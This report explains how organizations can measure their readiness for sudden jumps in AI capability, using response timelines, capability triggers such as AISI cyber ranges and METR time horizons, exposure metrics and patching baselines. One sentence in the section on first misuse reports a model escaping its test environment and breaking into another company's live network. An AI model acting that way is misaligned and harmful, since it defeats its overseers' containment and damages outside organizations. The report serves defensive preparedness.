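# Measuring an organization's readiness to absorb sudden jumps in AI capability

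## What readiness for a jump in AI capability means

A capability jump occurs when a new or newly available AI model has abilities that make an organization's existing controls or rules inadequate. Readiness is the capacity an organization has before a jump to respond to it quickly and safely. An organization can measure this capacity, while there is still time to improve it, by recording how long it takes to install a fix, test a model for weaknesses, change a rule or switch off a system. Most of the methods come from computer security, software operations, disaster recovery and pandemic preparedness, where people have timed such responses for far longer than in AI.

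Measuring readiness means finding out whether an organization will cope with a much stronger AI model before that model arrives. One recent example of such a model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. After models of this kind appeared in 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked financial firms how they were using and preparing for them. Firms replied that flaws were emerging faster than they could deal with them, and in its summary the FCA called organizational readiness "the primary challenge". Several firms described the new models as a stress test. Some had begun with small, targeted trials, through which they learned where checking results got stuck, who was responsible for repairs in practice, and whether their procedures for changing live systems could handle more work.

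These are firms' own accounts, and the FCA gives no figures for them, so they show where the problems are but not how large they are. The firms also found their bottlenecks only after they had the new models, and measuring readiness is an attempt to find them sooner.

### Developers, users and exposed organizations

What an organization must do after a jump depends on where it stands in relation to the model.

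The company that develops a model meets the jump first, and it can usually hold the model back while others prepare. Its staff must work out what the model can do, look for ways it could be misused, fix the problems they find and check the fixes. They must then decide who may have access and on what terms. They also have to revise the company's internal rules, since they will probably be using the model before any customer does. They must warn people outside the company too. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to work with leading technology developers and security agencies on preparing the industry.

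An organization that uses AI gets the new model from a supplier, sometimes as a routine upgrade, but its existing safeguards were designed for the old model. Typical safeguards listed by the FCA include limits on what a model has permission to do, human approval for riskier actions, and controls on access to sensitive systems and data. After a jump, somebody has to check whether these still work for a more capable system. The organization must also cope with what the model produces. Firms told the FCA that without good tools and expert checking, a model can produce large numbers of findings that are technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. Even after experts had rejected a large share, the genuine flaws that remained could put heavy pressure on the engineers who had to fix them.

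An organization can be exposed even if it uses no AI, because other people do. If a company's software contains unnoticed flaws, the company becomes more vulnerable as soon as attackers get a model that is good at finding them, even though nothing inside the company has changed. The remedy is usually a patch, a small change to software that repairs a flaw. The software's maker issues the patch, and every organization that runs the software has to install it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has advised all organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent patches, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

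Australia's signals intelligence agency advises exposed organizations not to count on a delay between the appearance of a powerful model and attackers getting hold of it. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the agency cited research in which cheap models that anyone can download reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers are many months behind the frontier. In an emergency briefing, the SANS Institute (2026), a security training body, and its partners described the time to a working attack as shrinking "from weeks to hours". By November, Britain's financial regulators were giving a similar warning in a set of non-binding practices for firms, as Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported.

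An exposed organization cannot retrain the model, restrict it or turn it off, so it can only change its own defences. In a joint statement of May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to be ready to repair flaws that third parties find "at scale", and to recover quickly from disruption. Sometimes an organization needs to change a rule. Many security teams repair flaws in order of severity and leave the minor ones for later. Firms told the FCA that the new models can combine several low-rated flaws into one route of attack, so this rule can stop protecting an organization even when everyone follows it.

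Nearly all of this guidance concerns computer security, but a new model can create the same kind of exposure elsewhere. For example, it could pass a school's take-home exam or imitate callers to a bank that identifies them by voice.

Many organizations are in more than one position. A bank with an AI assistant for its staff is both a user and exposed, and a developer is normally all three. The positions also depend on one another. For example, an exposed company cannot install a patch that its supplier has not yet written. Some firms in the FCA's review had started asking their suppliers how fast they could make repairs.

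### Readiness to adopt AI

Most scores sold or published under the name "AI readiness" estimate how well an organization is set up to adopt AI and profit from it, which is different from being ready for a jump in AI capability.

The *AI Readiness Index Methodology* from Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, is a typical example. It rates organizations on 49 indicators under six headings: strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture. An indicator earns 100% for full deployment, 25–50% for partial deployment and nothing for none. Cisco weights the headings by importance and counts an organization that scores 86 or more as "fully prepared". For the 2025 edition, Cisco surveyed 8,000 senior leaders at organizations with more than 500 employees. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Look-up Tool* describes the top group as four times more likely than others to move pilot projects into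 production and 50% more likely to see measurable returns, so "prepared" here means prepared to get value out of AI.

The scoring rule is the weak point when judging readiness for jumps. It awards points for how much an organization has put in place, regardless of how long the organization would need to change or withdraw any of it. Two companies with complete AI policies would earn the same credit for them even if one could rewrite its policy in a week and the other needed nine months.

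An organization can even gain one kind of readiness while losing the other. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026), from a seller of business software, gives the average organization a score of 51, up from 35 a year earlier, and measures success by return on investment, which averaged 160% for the most advanced fifth. In the same survey, 59% of organizations were using AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own, but only 26% had systems to manage governance and compliance. The index gives some credit for control, since governance is one of the seven headings under which it measures progress. Still, an organization that adds agents faster than controls can rise on a scale of adoption while leaving itself more to recheck when a stronger model arrives.

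Some newer instruments come closer to the safety question. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026) scores how well organizations defend themselves against attack. Speed makes up a quarter of the score, and "friction", meaning disconnected teams, scattered data and skills gaps, makes up half. Cisco chose the weight for friction because six in ten of the 8,000 security practitioners it surveyed named something organizational when asked what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident. That makes it reasonable to measure friction, but recollections of one incident can't establish that a friction score predicts the next.

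In *AI Exposure and AI Resilience*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) examine how well a software company can respond to change caused by AI. They score the pressure on the company separately from its ability to respond, because a company can face heavy pressure and still be good at adapting. They focus on commercial responses involving products, margins and customers, and they propose a procedure for validating the scores but do not yet report results from it. The separation is still useful for measuring readiness for a jump in AI capability, because a single number would hide both how hard the jump hits an organization and how well the organization responds.

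### Absorptive capacity and readiness for change

Two ideas from research on organizations stand behind the subject. (A neighbouring field, resilience engineering, studies how organizations keep working under strain that nobody planned for.)

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it "to commercial ends". They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know. As one example, they cite students who already knew the programming language Pascal and learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first language. In their account, organizations learn in a similar way, but the knowledge must also pass from the people who first encounter it to the people who can use it.

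Many organizations rely on one expert or one team to follow outside developments and explain them to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal think this works poorly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody can know in advance which department a development will matter to. In those conditions, they think a firm does better when many of its people have outside contacts. A firm also cannot simply buy the ability to absorb new technology when it needs it, because new hires and consultants don't know the firm's routines and can learn them only by working there. In the worst case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and loses the knowledge it would need to see that the field has become important. It therefore sees no reason to invest, while catching up grows more expensive.

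Applied to AI, the argument implies that the organizations least able to judge a new model may also be the least aware of that weakness, so their self-assessments should be treated with distrust. It also suggests that adoption contributes something to readiness, because people who work with models every day are better placed to notice when one can do something new. But this is an analogy, since Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on companies' research and development spending and were concerned with commercial ends. A firm may quickly recognize how a new model could make money but be slow to recognize the damage it could do.

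The other idea comes from health care. Weiner (2009), in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*, defines readiness as a shared state of mind in which an organization's members are resolved to carry out a change and believe that together they can. Weiner classes money, staff and structure as capacity, which matters because people consider it when judging whether a change is feasible. Readiness for a capability jump, as defined at the outset, is closer to Weiner's capacity, but the psychological part still matters. A company may have the engineers to fix everything in a week and still take months if half its managers doubt that the problem is real.

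Weiner also insists that readiness is specific to a particular change. A hospital may be very ready to introduce electronic medical records but quite unready for a new scheduling system. This makes it hard to measure readiness for AI models that do not exist yet, because staff cannot say whether they feel prepared for a change when nobody knows what it will involve. In discussing how to build questionnaires, Weiner suggests a partial solution, which is to look for courses of action that recur across many changes. These are fairly easy to name for capability jumps. Whatever the next model can do, someone will probably have to test it, update software, rewrite a rule or stop a system.

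People can also misjudge their own readiness. Weiner notes that judgments of capability are more predictive when they are based on rich, accurate information, preferably from direct experience. A team that has shut down a system in a drill has better grounds for confidence than one that has only read the procedure.

### Indicators and outcomes

An outcome is what we ultimately want to know. Here the main outcome is response latency, the time from a capability jump to a safe response. A response counts as safe only if it addresses the new capability and someone has checked that it works. An indicator is something easier to observe that stands in for the outcome, and a leading indicator is one measured before the event to predict how it will go. For example, the time an office takes to empty in a fire drill is a leading indicator of whether everyone will get out of a real fire.

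Predictive validity is the degree to which a score taken beforehand matches the outcome observed afterwards. Consistent answers to a questionnaire do not establish that it can predict whether a change will succeed. In 2014, *Organizational readiness for implementing change* introduced a 12-item questionnaire, based on Weiner's theory, that asks staff how far they agree with statements about what "we" are ready to do. The paper recommends asking several people in each unit, because the answers of one person, such as the chief executive, are unlikely to give valid data. A decade later, *Implementing the organizational readiness for change survey*, a study of a midwifery programme in Sierra Leone, gave the questionnaire's two scales consistency scores of 0.91 and 0.89 out of a possible 1, which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others on the same scale. The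 same study noted that the questionnaire still needed more evidence of predictive validity.

This report returns to four indicators. Update cadence is how often and how fast an organization installs fixes and new versions of its software and models. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to expose weaknesses, and red-team turnaround is the time from when the team gets access to a model until the serious weaknesses have been found, fixed and retested. Policy revision latency is the time from a capability jump until a revised rule takes effect. Halt time is the time from the decision to stop an AI system until it has stopped.

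Red-team turnaround is most useful to developers, and update cadence to exposed organizations. Halt time matters to any organization that runs its own AI systems. All of these organizations have rules that may need to change.

Official guidance already addresses these quantities indirectly, mostly through questions. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) suggests that senior leaders ask their security teams how they would manage if they had to patch more often, and what came out of their last tabletop exercise, a rehearsal in which staff talk through an emergency. A team can answer both questions with a vague "quite well", whereas an indicator requires a figure in days or minutes and the records that support it.

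The measurements have to cover stability as well as speed. The FCA asks firms whether they can speed up repairs without destabilizing their own operations. A bank that installs a patch within the hour but crashes its payment system in doing so has not responded safely.

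## Defining the jump and the safe response

Two organizations can report very different response times to the same model because they start counting on different days. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model around 18 November, and AISI announced its results on 1 December. If a company finished its response on 16 December, it took 15 days counting from AISI's announcement, about 28 from the launch, and at least 36 from when the model first existed. An organization therefore has to define when the clock starts and ends before it measures anything, so that its managers can't pick the dates that make them look best.

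### When the clock starts

A capability jump has at least five candidate dates, and they suit different organizations.

| Date | What happens | Whom it suits as a start |
|---|---|---|
| Internal availability | The developer's own staff can first use the model | Developers |
| Announcement | The developer tells the public what the model can do | Exposed organizations |
| General release | Any customer can use the model | Organizations that use AI |
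| Open-weight equivalent | Anyone can download a model with similar abilities | Exposed organizations, as a deadline |
| First misuse | Somebody does harm with the new ability | Nobody, but it is a useful check on the other dates |

A developer should start counting from the day a model becomes available internally, because its staff are working with it from then on. Even this date needs care, since models change during development. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. Some people who thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early copy. A developer should therefore log the day any checkpoint first passes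 a danger threshold in its tests. Outsiders can seldom confirm such dates. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

For an organization that uses AI, the response time starts when the new model becomes available to its staff or in its products. If a supplier replaces the model behind an existing service, the response time starts on the day of the replacement. Because staff can also open personal accounts, the latest defensible start is the model's general release, even for a company that has not bought the model.

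Choosing when to start timing the response is hardest for exposed organizations, because their controls become inadequate when an attacker gets the new ability, and nobody publishes that date. The nearest visible event is the release of an equivalent open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall once people have downloaded it. But equivalence is hard to define. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a startup, that small downloadable models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized, though building an attack on a flaw takes much more than spotting it. By August, Johnson (2026) was reporting in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models. Since Australia's signals agency advises organizations not to count on any delay, the prudent course is to start timing at the announcement and treat the open-weight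 release as the deadline.

The first misuse of a model comes too late to serve as the start date, and its timing is also hard to establish. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, offers three candidates. The first is an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network, and in mid-August suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations. The espionage campaign predates the Mythos Preview announcement by months, so it cannot mark the start of that model's misuse. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, but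 this increase does not date the first use of any particular model. A confirmed case of misuse is still worth recording, because if it falls before an organization's chosen start date, that date was wrong.

Sometimes an ability becomes available without a new model. When Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Then a cheap harness, software that gives a model tools and steers it through a task, closed the gap. An organization that logs only model releases would miss such a change, so it should log important new harnesses too.

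### Outside measurements as triggers

Most organizations cannot test a frontier model themselves, but they can agree on triggers, outside events that oblige them to begin an assessment. A usable trigger has a source, a threshold and a named person who watches for it.

AISI's cyber ranges are a good source of evidence on AI capability in computer security. A cyber range is a simulated company network that a tester or a model attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The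 Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

Both of those networks were small and poorly defended. The third range, Zero Energy, took AISI five months to build and had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin noted that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

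Ranges make good triggers because each one represents a kind of network. The April result mattered most to organizations with weak security. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the December result also concerned those that had followed good practice and thought it was enough, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. An exposed company might define its trigger as "a model completes, in at least one attempt, a range that resembles our network more closely than any range completed before." The phrase "at least one" matters because a manager in no hurry to act could otherwise read 3 successes in 10 attempts as a failure.

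The results are limited because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Zero Energy therefore shows what a model can do for someone who has got around its safeguards. That is the right case for an exposed organization to plan for, but it is less informative about a safeguarded product that a company's own staff use. A range also stops being useful as a trigger once models solve it reliably, and results reach the public late. AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results 18 days after it finished testing.

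METR's time horizons offer a more gradual measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can do, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

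If horizons double every 3.6 months, an annual policy review is too infrequent. Over m months, horizons grow by a factor of 2 to the power m/3.6, which is about 10-fold between annual reviews and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. If a company writes its rules when the best models can handle three-hour tasks, the best models will handle tasks of a little over five hours after a quarter and 30-hour tasks after a year. When a jump arrives at a random time, the next review is also six months away on average under an annual schedule, but only about six weeks away under a quarterly one.

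The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, annual growth is between 8-fold and 13-fold, and the case against annual reviews holds across that range. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even without such an error, estimates for single models are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4, so a company that set its trigger at eight hours could not have said whether this model had reached it.

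It is therefore safer to base the trigger on growth, such as a doubling since the last review. At the current pace, that would mean about three assessments a year. The current and previous figures must come from the same set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the numbers shifted a little.

A trigger of this kind also needs a calendar-based backup. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some models. When Metavert read METR's time-horizons page on 6 October, the last logged update was from 8 May. A company that relied on the page alone would have received no alert for five months, during which Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.

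METR measures these horizons largely on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It has found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times longer.

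A software company can use METR's trend more or less directly, but a hospital or a school should treat it only as a reason to do its own checks. Either could keep a short list of tasks that its current rules assume AI cannot do, such as passing a particular exam, and try each new model on them.

### Jumps, steep trends and false alarms

Researchers disagree about whether AI progress comes in jumps or as a steep trend that organizations notice late, and results for Mythos Preview partly support both views. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos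 Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

That lead was mostly in exploit development, which turns a known flaw into a working attack. Progress in finding flaws looks more like a trend. Intel 471, a security firm, notes that months before the Mythos Preview announcement, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. In February it identified 112 issues in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* shows that the monthly count of serious flaws at twenty large vendors was also rising by February. So a company surprised in April by the number of flaws had missed about two months of warning, but there were far fewer signs that working attacks were coming.

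Part of the disagreement is about how to measure AI ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can tell from a chart whether a model was a big leap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

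An organization does not have to settle whether AI capability rises suddenly or steadily. A capability jump, as defined here, depends on the organization's controls as much as on the model, and a control can fail suddenly even when models improve steadily, much as a slowly rising river floods a town once it tops the wall. The organization needs to know how close the best models are to defeating each control. It also needs to check often, because a steady tenfold rise over a year will seem like a jump to anyone who checks only once a year.

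Frequent checks for a jump produce false alarms, but cautious readers of the evidence can also miss a real one. On 12 May 2026, *The Mythos Hype Index* (2026), from the security vendor Barracuda, gave the excitement about AI-discovered flaws a "hype score" of 94 because published vulnerabilities had not yet surged. Barracuda counted all published vulnerabilities, while Epoch AI counted only serious ones reported by 21 notable organizations. Epoch AI found that these were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, and that by June the monthly count was more than 3.5 times the record from before Mythos Preview.

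Vulnerability counts are poor triggers because they lag behind the AI capability, depend on which reporting bodies are included, and are revised later. Epoch AI (2026), for example, raised the old monthly record from roughly 440 to roughly 490. Part of the spike may also come from more people looking for vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examines 100 reporting bodies individually and criticizes others for combining a hand-picked group and declaring a spike.

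A simple rule from decision theory for setting the threshold is to act when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the work of acting divided by the work that acting would save if it is. Suppose a missed jump would take a company 200 staff-days to repair. An assessment that takes 5 staff-days and would prevent that repair work is worth doing if more than 1 alarm in 40 is real. An emergency rebuild that takes 100 staff-days is worth doing only if the alarm is more likely real than not. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is typical enough to suggest that companies should assess on weak evidence and make major changes only on strong evidence. The company should also log its false alarms, because a team that raises the alarm at every release will miss few jumps, but its colleagues may stop listening.

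### The six stages of a response

The clock stops at a safe response, meaning one that someone has checked. Six stages lead there, and each should leave a dated record.

| Stage | What people do | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A responsible person learns of the new ability | First ticket or message about it |
| Assess | Staff work out which controls it defeats, preferably by testing | Dated assessment that lists the affected systems |
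| Decide | Someone with authority chooses a response | Recorded decision |
| Contain | Staff limit the danger for now, for example by restricting access | Entry in each system's change log |
| Change | Staff put a lasting control or rule in place | Deployment record, or the date the rule takes effect |
| Verify | Someone tests the change against the new ability | Dated test result |

The order can vary, and a bank may disconnect a system before assessing it. If the bank then finds that every control still holds, and a test supports that finding, there was no capability jump for that bank, and it closes the log as a false alarm.

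The gaps between timestamps show where the time went. The first gap, from the start of the clock to notice, is the easiest to overlook, because an organization's own records begin only when someone notices. It can measure this gap only against an outside date. Work on critical infrastructure already uses part of the sequence. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in sectors such as energy and water, propose the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging AI systems in operation. That is a sensible thing to time, but it leaves out the delay before detection and everything after containment. (How much each stage should count in an overall score is a separate problem.)

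Verification is the easiest stage to skip, and skipping it can make a bad response look like a fast one. A company might ban a new model the day after its release and so, on paper, change its rule in one day. But if staff find the model useful, some will keep using it through personal accounts. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI, meaning use that nobody has approved or documented, with no risk assessment, logging or oversight. The company may now be worse off than before the ban, because it can no longer see what these staff do with the model. To verify the ban, it could check network traffic to the model's website or survey staff anonymously. The response becomes safe on the day such a check shows that the use has stopped or moved to an approved service.

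The opposite mistake is to adopt the model quickly without checks. Another company might switch its AI assistant to the new model within a day of release and score very well on update cadence. But a limit on which files the assistant may open may have held only because the old model never found a way around it. Thapa and colleagues observe that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI agents and generative AI faster than their assurance methods are maturing, which makes this a realistic worry. The measured response time should not end until someone has tested the old limits and approval steps against the new model.

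### Response latency and exposure

An organization usually has many systems to protect, and they do not all become safe on the same day. It can summarize its response latencies with a median, and it can calculate its exposure by adding up the days each affected system went without a working control. The median can be low even when exposure is high, for example if a few systems go unprotected for a long time.

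Suppose two firms each have ten affected systems. Firm A puts a checked control on eight of them on day 5 and on the other two on day 90. Firm B covers all ten on day 15. Firm B does better on exposure, with 10 × 15 = 150 system-days against firm A's 8 × 5 + 2 × 90 = 220, even though its median latency is 15 days and firm A's is 5.

The median doesn't depend on how slow the slowest systems are. It would still be 5 days if firm A had taken a year over the last two, or if they were still unprotected when data collection ended (statisticians call these censored cases). Exposure includes their full delay. If every unprotected system runs the same small daily risk of a break-in, the expected number of break-ins is that risk multiplied by the exposure. At a daily risk of one in a thousand, firm A should expect 0.22 break-ins and firm B 0.15. Firm A would have matched firm B if it had finished its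 last two systems on day 55.

The assumption of equal daily risk may be wrong, though. If attackers strike mainly in the first days after a jump, which is more plausible as the time to a working attack shrinks, firm A's approach is safer. Over the first ten days, A accumulates only 60 system-days of exposure while B accumulates 100, and on day 10 A has two open systems while B still has ten. Exposure also counts every system equally, even if the two systems A leaves open longest handle customers' payments. It is best to report the median, the slowest system and the exposure together, with a list of the systems that stayed open longest.

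For comparability, a system's exposure stops accumulating while verified containment is in place, but response latency continues until someone has verified the lasting change. Dividing exposure by the number of affected systems gives a fairer comparison between firms of different sizes. Here, that is 22 days per system for A and 15 for B.

Both firms must also count from the same date. If both started counting ten days earlier, each firm's exposure would rise by 100 system-days and B's would still be lower. But if A counted from the release and B from an announcement ten days before it, B's exposure would be 250 system-days against A's 220, and B would look less safe despite keeping more careful records.

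## Measuring update and patching speed

Published medians for the time organizations take to fix a dangerous flaw range from 9 to 87 days, and much of the difference comes from how people measure that time. Update cadence is still the best place to start measuring readiness, because most organizations already have tools that record which fixes reached which machines, and because no other indicator has as many outside figures for comparison.

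### From available fix to full installation

To measure how fast a patch spreads, an organization needs the date the supplier released it, a list of every system that needs it, and the date each system was confirmed patched. Confirmation should come from a new scan that no longer finds the flaw, because an installer can report success on a machine that still needs a restart. These records let staff calculate how long it took to cover 50%, 90% and 100% of the systems.

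All three percentages matter because the last few systems can take far longer to patch than the rest. Suppose a company has 200 affected servers. It patches 180 in the first week, 15 more by day 30, and the last 5 on day 120, because they run an old program that the patch would break. The company reached 90% in a week but took four months to reach 100%, and for most of that time an attacker could still have got in through any of the last five.

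The result also depends on how complete the list of systems is. A server missing from the list can't count as late, so a company with poor records may look faster than one with good ones. Comparing the list with an independent network scan shows roughly how much is missing.

Counting from the patch's release is a fair way to judge an organization's own work, but the danger can begin earlier. The security firm Flashpoint put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack at 44 days in 2025, down from 115 in 2024. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, from Qualys, which sells patching tools, puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically began before a patch existed. These averages are too far apart for either to be a safe basis for a patching deadline. If attacks come before the patch, fast patching only shortens the exposure, and the organization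 has to contain the danger some other way until the patch arrives.

An organization needs a similar record for its AI models, listing every system that uses a model and the exact version. A fix may be a new version of the model, a stricter filter on its output or narrower permissions. If the supplier hosts the model, it can replace the model for all its customers at once, and each customer then has to test its own safeguards against the replacement. If a company runs a downloaded model, nobody outside the company can update it, so the company has to find every copy itself, including any on staff laptops or inside products it bought from other firms.

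Installation dates alone can mislead, because a switch to a new model is safe only once staff have retested the old safeguards. Suppose a company has 12 AI systems, and its supplier moves nine of them to a new model on day 1. The company's staff finish retesting those nine on day 20, and they upgrade and test the other three by day 45. An installation log would show 75% coverage on day 1, but the company had no tested systems until day 20. The company should therefore record installation and testing dates separately. The public baselines that follow all concern software patches, so they are at best a rough guide to how fast organizations update models.

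### Why published medians differ

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that the patching figures come from more than 13,000 organizations. Verizon's report covers incidents through 31 October 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

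The rise in the median from 32 days to 43 may exaggerate the slowdown. According to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, the previous edition's 32-day figure was for flaws in network-edge equipment, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home. Organizations had fully fixed about 54% of those flaws. If the 43-day figure covers the whole catalogue, the two medians are for different sets of flaws. The fall from 38% to 26% is better evidence that organizations are falling behind.

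The credit-rating agency Moody's reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws in the same catalogue. The figure first appeared in April 2026 in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026), which examined about 9,500 organizations whose debt Moody's rates. Moody's repeated the figure in an October 2026 report, but the data date from February, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). This baseline therefore also predates Mythos Preview, and Moody's warned in October that repair times might have changed since the data were collected.

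The 43-day and 87-day figures differ partly because Verizon and Moody's treat unfixed flaws differently. If organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws during the year, they can hardly have fixed half of them within 43 days, so Verizon's median must mainly describe the flaws that were fixed. Moody's includes unfixed flaws and reports how long half of all flaws take to disappear, which gives a longer time.

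The two also use different data. Verizon uses records from companies that scan their customers' systems from the inside, while Moody's uses data from its affiliate Bitsight, which scans organizations from the internet and tracks only about 35% of the catalogue. Timing starts when Bitsight first detects a flaw, which may be days or weeks after disclosure, and the flaw counts as closed once Bitsight has not detected it for 15 days. A company that moved a vulnerable server behind a firewall would therefore appear to have fixed the flaw.

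*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, one of Verizon's data suppliers, gives a third figure: a median of 9 days from detection to closure. Qualys counts every instance, so one flaw on 500 machines counts 500 times, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organization has dealt with it everywhere.

| Source | Median | What counts as one case | Clock starts | Clock stops |
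|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi | 9 days | A flaw on one machine | Detection | That machine is fixed |
| Verizon | 43 days | A flaw in one organization | Detection | Every affected machine is fixed |
| Moody's | 87 days | A flaw on one internet-facing system | First sighting by an outside scan | Scans no longer see it |

The difference between the time to fix a typical machine and the time to fix every machine could by itself explain the gap between 9 and 43 days. Suppose each unpatched machine has an even chance of getting its fix in any nine-day period, independently of the others. Half the machines are fixed by day 9, but the median time until the last one is fixed is about 44 days for a company with 20 affected machines and about 65 days for one with 100. This is only an illustration, since real machines are not independent and one update often reaches hundreds at once. Still, a company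 that takes 12 days to patch a typical machine is not necessarily well ahead of Verizon's 43-day figure.

### Counting flaws that are still open

Many patching reports give the average age of the flaws a team closed. This average leaves out flaws that are still open, including the slowest cases.

Suppose a team finds ten flaws on the same day. It fixes four of them, on days 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the other six are still open on day 60. The average time to fix the four closed flaws is (5 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 18.75 days, which makes the team look fast even though most of its flaws are still open. Fewer than half have closed, so the team knows only that the median for all ten is more than 60 days. The average for all ten must be at least 43.5 days, even if the team fixes the remaining six immediately.

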